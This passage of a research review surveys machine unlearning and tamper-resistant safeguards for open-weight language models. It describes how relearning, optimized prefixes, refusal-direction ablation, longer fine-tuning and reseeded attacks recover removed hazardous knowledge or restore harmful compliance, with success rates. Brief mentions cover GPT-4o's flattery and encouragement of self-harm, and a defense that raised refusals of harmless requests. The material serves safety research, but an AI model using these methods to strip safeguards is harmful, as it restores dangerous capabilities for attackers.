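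The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions. The table shows the scores after each kind of training, with and without an attack.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 samples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 samples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing directions from activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
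| Adding an optimized prefix to the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The retain set excludes the forgotten material by design, so the model could hardly have learned the answers from ten of its samples. With 1,000 such samples, all three versions recovered fully.

Łucki and colleagues found the directions by comparing the activations of the original and unlearned models on the same questions, layer by layer. They then removed the differences, much as an attacker removes a refusal direction. They also devised a version of the attack that doesn't need the original model.

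Every attack in the table brought back more from the RMU model than from the model with refusal training. Part of that gap may come from general damage, since refusal training had lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 49.7%, while RMU had lowered it only to 57.1%. RMU did better when the researchers tried to read answers directly from the inner layers, where they got at most 31.8%, compared with 48.2% from the model with refusal training. NPO held up best under most of the attacks, but it also reduced general ability, lowering the MMLU score to 52.1%.

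The prefix attack shows that a static evaluation had made RMU look more robust than it was. Earlier tests had found that GCG, the gradient attack on text, didn't work against RMU. Łucki and colleagues warn that the noise RMU adds to activations is enough to make standard GCG fail, much as obfuscated gradients made attacks on image classifiers fail in 2018. They gave more weight to the early tokens and placed the optimized text before the question, to keep the model from detecting a dangerous topic. Using only six questions, they found a prefix that worked across the test.

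Neither the prefix nor the removal of directions changes the weights or adds any knowledge of biology. Whatever they bring back must already have been in the weights, which mostly answers the question for RMU. A high multiple-choice score doesn't mean the model can give useful help, though. With some prefixes the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that restored the highest scores didn't always restore readable text.

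RMU has also failed within its own threat model. Deeb and Roger note that people had jailbroken an RMU model with hand-written prompts, although it resisted many automated attacks.

### Relearning from harmless text

A relearning attack is brief further training that brings back knowledge a model was supposed to have unlearned. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that the training text can be harmless. They took 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, had GPT write general background paragraphs from the articles, and checked that none of the paragraphs directly answered an evaluation question. Then they fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr on the paragraphs, asked them 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and had a language model grade the replies from 1 to 10.

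| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient ascent plus ordinary training on a retain set | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The original model averaged 5.92. The figures for the unlearned models come from versions in which unlearning adjusted only a small set of added weights. This made the knowledge easier to recover, but versions in which unlearning adjusted all the weights were vulnerable too.

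In another experiment, Hu and colleagues made a model forget the Harry Potter books, then trained it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" before this training and "Hermione Granger" after it.

Hu and colleagues explain this with a small artificial example. They trained Llama 2 7B to memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the same lists, cut off right after "Anthony". The model began writing "Mark" again, although "Mark" never followed "Anthony" in the new training text. Unlearning had made each name improbable in its place but had not broken the link between them, so training the model to produce "Anthony" again also brought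 back "Mark".

The pair came back more often when the original link was stronger. After 17 steps of retraining, it came back in 100% of trials if it had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23% if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. The retraining text also affected the result. Retraining on lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of trials, and retraining on gibberish did so in 9%.

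The attack was less effective on models that had gone through more unlearning. Hu and colleagues easily recovered multiple-choice answers from a model unlearned with RMU, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences correctly.

### Could the retraining have taught the facts?

Defenders of unlearning can object that fine-tuning may teach a model the knowledge again rather than recover it. A model fine-tuned on biology articles may answer biology questions better because it has learned some biology from them. Hu and colleagues kept direct answers out of their fine-tuning text, but a model might still infer them by combining general background with the knowledge it was allowed to keep. If an attacker trains on the forgotten material itself, even a perfectly unlearned model will eventually answer correctly.

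Deeb and Roger answer this with a precise criterion. Let $\theta$ be the weights after the original training, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning and $Y$ the answer to some question. Unlearning has removed the answer if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The paper's example compares the real world, where the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, with a hypothetical one where it was founded in 1949 and the training data reflected that. After successful unlearning, the weights in the two worlds should differ only by the random variation between training runs. Someone who examined the weights with unlimited skill could do no better than guess between the two years.

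Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and have the model unlearn all of them. Then they split the facts at random into a large set $T$ and a small set $V$, retrain the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. Retraining on $T$ therefore can't teach the model the facts in $V$, but it can undo a general suppression of such facts. If the score on $V$ rises, unlearning had hidden the facts in $V$ without removing them.

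They summarize the result as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

The original model goes through the same retraining because practice with the question format can by itself raise a score. In a hypothetical example, unlearning reduces a model's accuracy to 30%. After retraining on $T$, the model scores 57% on $V$, while the original model scores 65% after the same retraining. The recovery rate is $57/65 \approx 88\%$.

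The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. A model that had lost every fact would still score about 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of $25/65 \approx 38\%$. If we count only accuracy above chance, the model in the example recovered $(57-25)/(65-25) = 80\%$.

### At least 88% for pretrained facts

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. They used three collections of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, its initial training on general text: the dates of 20th-century events, questions from unrelated areas of MMLU, and a version of WMDP with questions that shared information removed. To unlearn the facts, they tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers.

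The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning didn't do much to prevent recovery. On the event dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep had dropped to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

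They also built a harder case. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge had to still be there. The model also had to keep other birthdays of the same kind, so it had to hide specific people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining.

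The test can prove that knowledge was hidden but not that it was removed, because retraining on $T$ might not uncover $V$ if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also works only for separate facts, meaning facts that reveal nothing about one another, and a skill such as programming can't be split up that way.

### A more flattering result for facts added by fine-tuning

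Deeb and Roger included a fourth collection that paired random names with random birth years. No model could know these pairs beforehand, so they fine-tuned the models on them before unlearning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. Guessing gives at least 25%, so the attack recovered very little from models unlearned with those two methods.

Some researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. Unlearning a fact taught by fine-tuning may then only require undoing those changes. Facts learned in pretraining don't seem to be stored in a way that makes them as easy to remove.

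This matters because, as Łucki and colleagues point out, researchers often test unlearning on fictional information that the model hasn't seen before. This is convenient because the experimenter knows exactly what the model has learned and from where, but it may make a method look more thorough than it would be on dangerous knowledge from pretraining. The evidence for this comes from a single dataset. Still, the birthdays provided a useful control. A model that had never learned them scored at most 31.2% on $V$ after being retrained on $T$, which confirms that the facts in $T$ don't reveal those in $V$.

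### Copying the answers into a fresh model

Current methods may only hide knowledge because their objectives are crude. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by using the best objective possible. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. The English-only model fits the definition of ideal unlearning, since it never saw the Korean text to be forgotten. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model in both languages.

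By the output-based definition, a bilingual model trained to match the outputs of an English-only model has perfectly unlearned Korean. But when both models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained to match the same outputs but starting from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Experiments with multiplication and division showed the same pattern.

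This suggests that developers should first unlearn with an ordinary method, then distill the result into a fresh network. The fresh network learns from the unlearned model's outputs, so it has no access to knowledge that remains in that model but doesn't appear in those outputs. Networks distilled this way relearned the removed knowledge far more slowly than the models they copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

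Training a fresh model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. They set the weights to

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the network is completely new. More damage made the forgotten material harder to relearn and the repair more expensive. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

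Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks. On WMDP, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the method slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar tradeoff between the two. Lee and colleagues think they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015% as much text as pretraining did. A company that already distills its models to make them cheaper to run could unlearn first at little extra cost.

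### Changing directions that retraining doesn't restore

Xiao and colleagues try to improve unlearning without a fresh model. They measured activations on the forget set and ordered the directions in activation space by how much the activations vary along each. A few directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along those, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Along the minor directions much less came back. In a simplified model of training, they derive that the share recovered along direction $k$ is about

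$$1 - e^{-a\,\sigma_k^2\,n},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction, $n$ the number of retraining steps and $a$ a constant. If $a n = 3$, a direction with variance 1 recovers 95% and a direction with variance 0.01 recovers 3%.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to act on the remaining directions. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B using Deeb and Roger's procedure. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology. MLP Breaking, like Circuit Breakers, pushes internal outputs away from their original direction. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant directions from the gradient.

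| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 46.5% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

A score of 26.4% is close to chance, and general ability hardly suffered. This is the best result so far for unlearning applied after training, although most of the improvement was there without MCU. The result also covers only one kind of attack. Xiao and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, which had recovered knowledge from RMU, and a low score after retraining can mean that the facts are well hidden rather than removed. The attack's settings matter too. Deeb and Roger recovered the facts from a model built to resist fine-tuning when they searched widely over learning rates and training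 lengths.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

The surest way to keep a model from hiding dangerous knowledge is to avoid teaching it that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist. The stricter version of the filter removed every document with at least two such terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents during the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones.

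The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related text over 10,000 steps. The team reports that a few hundred steps or fewer were enough to undo earlier safeguards.

Filtering adds little work only if a developer is about to train a model anyway, and it can't fix a model that already exists. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Adding a version of Circuit Breakers helped against this, but no defense in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieved documents.

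Filtering whole documents removes harmless text along with the dangerous text, and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was only about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, and filtered models were ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

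Token filtering requires a classifier that can label single tokens. Rathi and Radford made one that uses a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining, but its mistakes weaken the effect, and lowering the threshold to catch more medical text also removes more of the other text. The token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, even though one might expect a model to need knowledge of a subject to recognize and refuse questions about it.

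### Keeping the knowledge in one place

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking, a method that lets the model learn the unwanted material but confines it to a small set of reserved weights in each layer. When a document is labelled "unwanted", training updates only the reserved weights. When a document is clearly harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to do without them. The remaining documents get ordinary training. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights by setting them to zero.

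This helps with labeling mistakes, which are the weak point of filtering. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialize, unlabeled documents on the same subject mostly update those weights too. In a test with English and Spanish stories, 144 million Spanish tokens were left unlabeled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was only as good as an ordinary model's after training on about one million Spanish tokens.

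Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then fine-tuned it on data that was half biology and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
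| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

Deeb and Roger had objected to counting steps this way because, without a baseline, nobody can tell whether recovering after 50 steps is fast. The filtered models provide that baseline. They were trained on little or no biology and need 325 to 350 steps to learn it, so a model that needs 50 must have had a great deal of it left. By this measure, the attack on RMU recovers knowledge, and the attack on Selective Gradient Masking teaches it.

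The method needs 5 to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. The models were tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, an attacker could still supply the missing information in the prompt. Unlike filtering, their method gives a developer two models from one training run, and the developer can keep the complete one for trusted users, such as medical researchers.

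### Training against the knowledge from the start

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed material from the training data and also trained the model against it, again using medicine as the stand-in. They filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens, and used the most medical of those as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on these examples, which made medical text less probable.

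The attacker fine-tunes the model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicts such text as well as a model trained without filtering. The table gives the results for models with about one billion parameters. The first two columns show how much each method raised the loss on general text and biology questions compared with no filtering, so lower is better.

| Method | General text | Biology questions | Tokens to recover |
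|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

With suppression, the attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. The factor was only about 3 for the smallest model, at 113 million parameters, so suppression seems to work better on larger models. It damaged the model's knowledge of biology more than document filtering alone did. The suppression steps also need extra compute, which Glarou and Jaggi leave out of their comparison.

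All these budgets are small. Even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.010% of the model's pretraining data, and the attack succeeded against every method within the budget that Glarou and Jaggi allowed. Their figure for filtering is also far below the 85 million tokens that Shilov and colleagues measured. The target is probably easier to reach here, because the unfiltered model learned medicine from educational web pages, so an attacker who trains directly on PubMed articles can match it on such articles partly by picking up their style. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one at the end of a longer attack, but by then it had lost its lead over token filtering.

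The token count also doesn't show why the suppressed model is slow to recover. The model might have less medical knowledge than a filtered model, or gradient ascent might have made some of its medical knowledge hard to reach. Deeb and Roger's test on independent facts could help distinguish these explanations, but Glarou and Jaggi didn't run it.

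## Can released model weights be made to resist retraining?

So far, released model weights have not been made to resist retraining for long. Several defenses make a released model harder to retrain for harmful use, but other researchers have undone most of that protection by repeating the original attacks with different random seeds, training for longer, or editing the weights without any training. The defenses that held up best also made the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

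A company that runs a chatbot can filter messages and correct mistakes after launch. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside tests found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can recall an open-weight model, and that anyone who runs one can switch off its filters. The defender acts only once, before release, so the attacker can examine the finished defense before choosing the data, the training method and the number of training steps.

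According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning can undo any safeguard given enough data and training steps. Tamper resistance, the ability of safeguards to survive changes to the weights, can therefore only increase the amount of data and training an attack needs.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea of adversarial training to a model's weights. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize

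$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $A(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack $A$. The loss $L_{\text{safe}}$ is small if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is small if the released model keeps its other abilities. The two constants set how much each loss counts.

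Training starts from a model that has already undergone unlearning with a method similar to RMU. In each of 750 rounds, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, measures $L_{\text{safe}}$ along the way, and adjusts the original weights. Differentiating through the whole attack is impractical for a large model, so the program computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack had only added a constant to them. BPDA uses a similar shortcut for steps without a useful derivative.

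Tamirisa and colleagues first used an $L_{\text{safe}}$ that rewarded raising the attacker's prediction loss. The model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. They then switched to rewarding entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, and the simulated attacker's loss stayed high throughout.

The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, where random guessing gives 25%. The figures after attack are averages over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long.

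| Subject | Undefended | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Other subjects, undefended and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

The protection lowered scores on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. A second version of TAR, meant to preserve refusals, was much less protective. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on that version, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model.

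### Noise in place of harmful activations

Rosati and colleagues tried to remove what a model would need to relearn harmful behavior. Their method, which they presented in *Representation Noising* (2024), is called RepNoise. Its training has three goals, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and they fit into one loss:

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} - \beta\,L_{\text{harm}} + \alpha\,D(h_{\text{harm}},\, \text{noise}).$$

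The first term preserves performance on harmless tasks, and the second makes harmful answers less probable. In the third, $D$ measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, so training pushes them toward noise. This was less effective alone, so Rosati and colleagues also had to suppress harmful predictions layer by layer. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that a high learning rate (larger training steps) could break the defense.

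### Making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that such defenses leave a basic problem in place, because the gradient on harmful examples still shows an attacker how to make the model more harmful. Their method, SEAM, lets the attacker follow that gradient but tries to make each step damage the model's general ability. The loss is

$$-\log L_{\text{harm}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\,\cos(g_{\text{harm}},\, g_{\text{ordinary}}),$$

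where $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{ordinary}}$ are the gradients of the prediction loss on harmful and ordinary examples. Minimizing the cosine turns the two gradients in opposite directions. Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_{\text{harm}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{ordinary}} = (-0.8, 0.6)$. An attacker who moves the weights by $(-0.1, 0)$ lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08.

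The first term in the SEAM loss makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more in the process. The second term trains the model to refuse. Computing the exact gradient of the cosine would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from how much each gradient changes when they shift the weights slightly.

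Mild attacks reportedly left the model mostly harmless, and intense ones made it useless. But the loss only controls the gradients at the released weights. After a few hundred steps of retraining, the weights have changed, and the two gradients may no longer be opposed.

### The same attacks with different seeds

In the first major break, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran the original attack on the RepNoise model that Rosati and colleagues had released, using the original code and no new attack algorithm. As they report in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they changed only the order of the training examples, by shuffling them, and repeated each attack with five random seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2.

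TAR failed in the same way. Its developers had reported that two attacks on biology knowledge failed completely and a third restored accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five random seeds, and the best run of every attack exceeded 60% accuracy. The published figures fell within the range they measured, but an attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best model.

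Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks on TAR failed. In the first few steps, the gradients were enormous and the loss rose sharply, and they suspect that the weights changed so much that the model broke. When they started with very small steps, increased them, and later reduced them again, the loss fell smoothly and the attack succeeded much more reliably. Switching from the developers' own training program to a widely used public one also made attacks on both defenses more reliable. The dangerous knowledge was still in the model, and TAR's protection seems to have come partly from numerical instability that disrupted the standard procedure for recovering it, similar to the obfuscated gradients of 2018.

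Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored the suppressed knowledge. Fine-tuning TAR on its retain set, the text whose content it was supposed to remember, restored most of its accuracy on the biology questions. RepNoise largely lost its safeguards after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Both defenses aimed to remove the information, but neither had done so. The first version of TAR could still produce this information without retraining. When Qi and colleagues put the test questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers, accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45%.

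Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported that TAR largely failed against LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. Their original average hid some of this weakness because only two of its 28 attacks used LoRA, while anyone who wants to break the model will simply use that method.

### What the TAR developers answered

Tamirisa and colleagues investigated these results and found two mistakes in their own work. Their retain set contained a significant amount of material the model was supposed to forget, which explained the weakness to chat formatting. They cleaned the data and trained a new model without this weakness, though Qi and colleagues found it overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that a software library had replaced their random seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented examples only in orders already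 used in TAR's training.

With these problems fixed, they confirmed that results at 1,000 steps depend on the order of the data. They now base their claim on 500 steps, at which they found consistent resistance across seeds for nearly all their attacks. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier claim of 5,000 steps. Their attacks, which ran for 1,000 steps, refute that claim but not the one for 500. The revised paper still reports uneven resistance to LoRA.

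Tamirisa and colleagues add that when TAR keeps an attacker from recovering the dangerous knowledge, the attacked model usually does badly on other subjects too. They consider this the attacker's problem. The poor performance fits the explanation that the attack breaks the model, and it means TAR also works partly by self-destruction. The same damage could affect ordinary users whose training data includes some of the forbidden material. Safe fine-tuning is possible in some cases, since training on economics texts raised TAR's economics score by 5.0 points and barely changed its biology score.

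### Fifteen defenses and four templates

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that these failures have a common cause. They sorted fifteen defenses by training loss and found four templates, each of which protects against a limited model of the attacker.

| Template | Examples | What the defender assumes about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model safe under small changes to its weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | It stays close to the released model |
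| Remove information from harmful activations | RepNoise | It needs the information that training removed |
| Simulate an attack and prepare for the result | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | It resembles the short simulated one |
| Tie harmful learning to general damage | SEAM, SDD | It can't break the tie |

For the first template, the defender minimizes

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

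plus a term for general ability. Here $L_{\text{align}}$ is small for a safe and useful model, and $\Delta$ is a set of small changes. This is the formula for adversarial training with weights or activations in place of pixels. But an attack on an image has to keep the change small, and an attack on downloaded weights doesn't. Sooner or later, training can carry the model out of $\Delta$.

### Training for longer

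Zloczower and colleagues tested this prediction on six of the defenses: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each to four open-weight models and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. The attacker fine-tuned on 9,000 harmful answers for three passes, or 3,375 steps. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scored responses from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

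In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs, the defenses also did little to delay the increase, which came during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as it took on the undefended model.

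An increase of 0.022 is hardly a successful attack, though, so "all 72" overstates how uniform the result was. The clearest exception was VAA, which trains under small weight changes and emphasizes the safety examples the model handles worst. On Zephyr 7B, it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. The VAA-trained model was already much less capable at release, scoring 0.425 on a set of ability tests, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr.

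Other attacks made models more harmful but also less capable. On Qwen3 8B at the highest learning rate, the VAA model's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while its ability score fell from 0.455 to 0.255. That is roughly what guessing would give, so an attacker would gain little from the model. Zephyr lost less ability with CTRAP, which trains a model to collapse after a simulated attack. Its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its ability score fell from 0.574 to 0.501. Llama 2 with Vaccine became both more harmful and more capable.

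Zloczower and colleagues deliberately used a weak attack. They trained only on harmful examples and varied only the length of training, so that nobody could attribute the result to a cleverer method. A real attacker could mix in ordinary examples to preserve the model's abilities, which might have prevented the damage to some of the models. However, each run used a single seed, and the six defenses didn't include TAR, RepNoise or SEAM. Qi and colleagues' results cover TAR and RepNoise. The prediction that longer training would defeat SEAM rests on the argument about templates.

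### Attacks that need no retraining

TAR and SEAM both assume the attacker will fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav used refusal-direction ablation instead. This attack takes no gradient steps, so it does not trigger SEAM's trap or resemble TAR's simulated attacks. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B before and after ablation, for three sets of harmful requests.

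| Requests | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13%, 85% | 2%, 73% | 5%, 26% |
| AdvBench | 5%, 97% | 0%, 96% | 4%, 62% |
| HarmBench | 7%, 97% | 1%, 93% | 29%, 33% |

Ablation is outside the threat models of TAR and SEAM, so the result doesn't contradict their developers' claims. But anyone who has the weights can use ablation with few resources. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same objection, arguing that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than retraining takes.

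The high figures also depend on how Kuo and colleagues counted successes. They edited one layer at a time at three different strengths, which gave 96 edited versions of the model. They counted a request as a success if any of the 96 versions gave a harmful answer. No single version answered 73% of the requests. They also measured how success on BeaverTails depends on the number of edits, using edits picked at random in some tests and those that had worked best on a separate set of requests in others.

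| Edits tried | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% |
| One, at random | 4% | 5% |
| One, picked in advance | 58% | 6% |
| Ten, picked in advance | 70% | 15% |
| All 96 | 73% | 26% |

SEAM has a real weakness, because a single well-chosen edit produces most of the attack's gain. That edit also leaves the model's abilities nearly intact, lowering MMLU accuracy from 63.0% to 61.5%. For TAR, one such edit gains almost nothing on these requests, and most of the 26% comes from making many attempts. An attacker could still keep several edited copies and use whichever one answers.

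TAR's advantage is still uncertain. The paper's main comparison reports a 33% attack success rate against TAR on HarmBench, but its results by number of edits show 77% for what should be the same search. In a separate experiment, ablation succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests against TAR. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own version of TAR, which simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps. Its MMLU accuracy was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, so part of its resistance may come from reduced capability.

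### Training against ablation

Kuo and colleagues propose a fix called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which Heretic's stronger search partly defeated in the tests described earlier. At each step, the training program computes a refusal direction for every layer and removes the one whose absence makes harmful answers most probable. It then calculates a weight change that would make those answers less probable in the edited model and applies that change to the original weights.

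ART can be combined with other defenses. The table gives attack success rates on BeaverTails for Llama 3.1 8B from the separate experiment.

| Defense | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Each method mainly helps against the attack it simulates, and ART alone does nothing against fine-tuning. With the best combination, one attack still succeeds 43.0% of the time and the other 67.0%. SEAM's fine-tuning figure doesn't show whether its trap works, because it doesn't measure how capable the model remained after the attack. On a small Gemma model, ART alone raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

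### A common test for 21 models

Defense papers use different attacks and measures of harm, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. Without this limit, the search would sometimes have picked a broken model. Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% when the search selected only for harmfulness.

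Every model's StrongREJECT score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to comply with harmful requests that come with a jailbreak. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84, only slightly higher than the 0.82 for plain fine-tuning on harmful examples. A few tests on larger models gave no sign that size helps a model resist these attacks. Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 under one attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

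Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had released, including one with circuit breakers. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, the largest improvement of the five, but the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and the rest from not following the answer format. A defense called CRL gave some protection against accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, after which its average harm score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. It made no real difference against malicious attacks.

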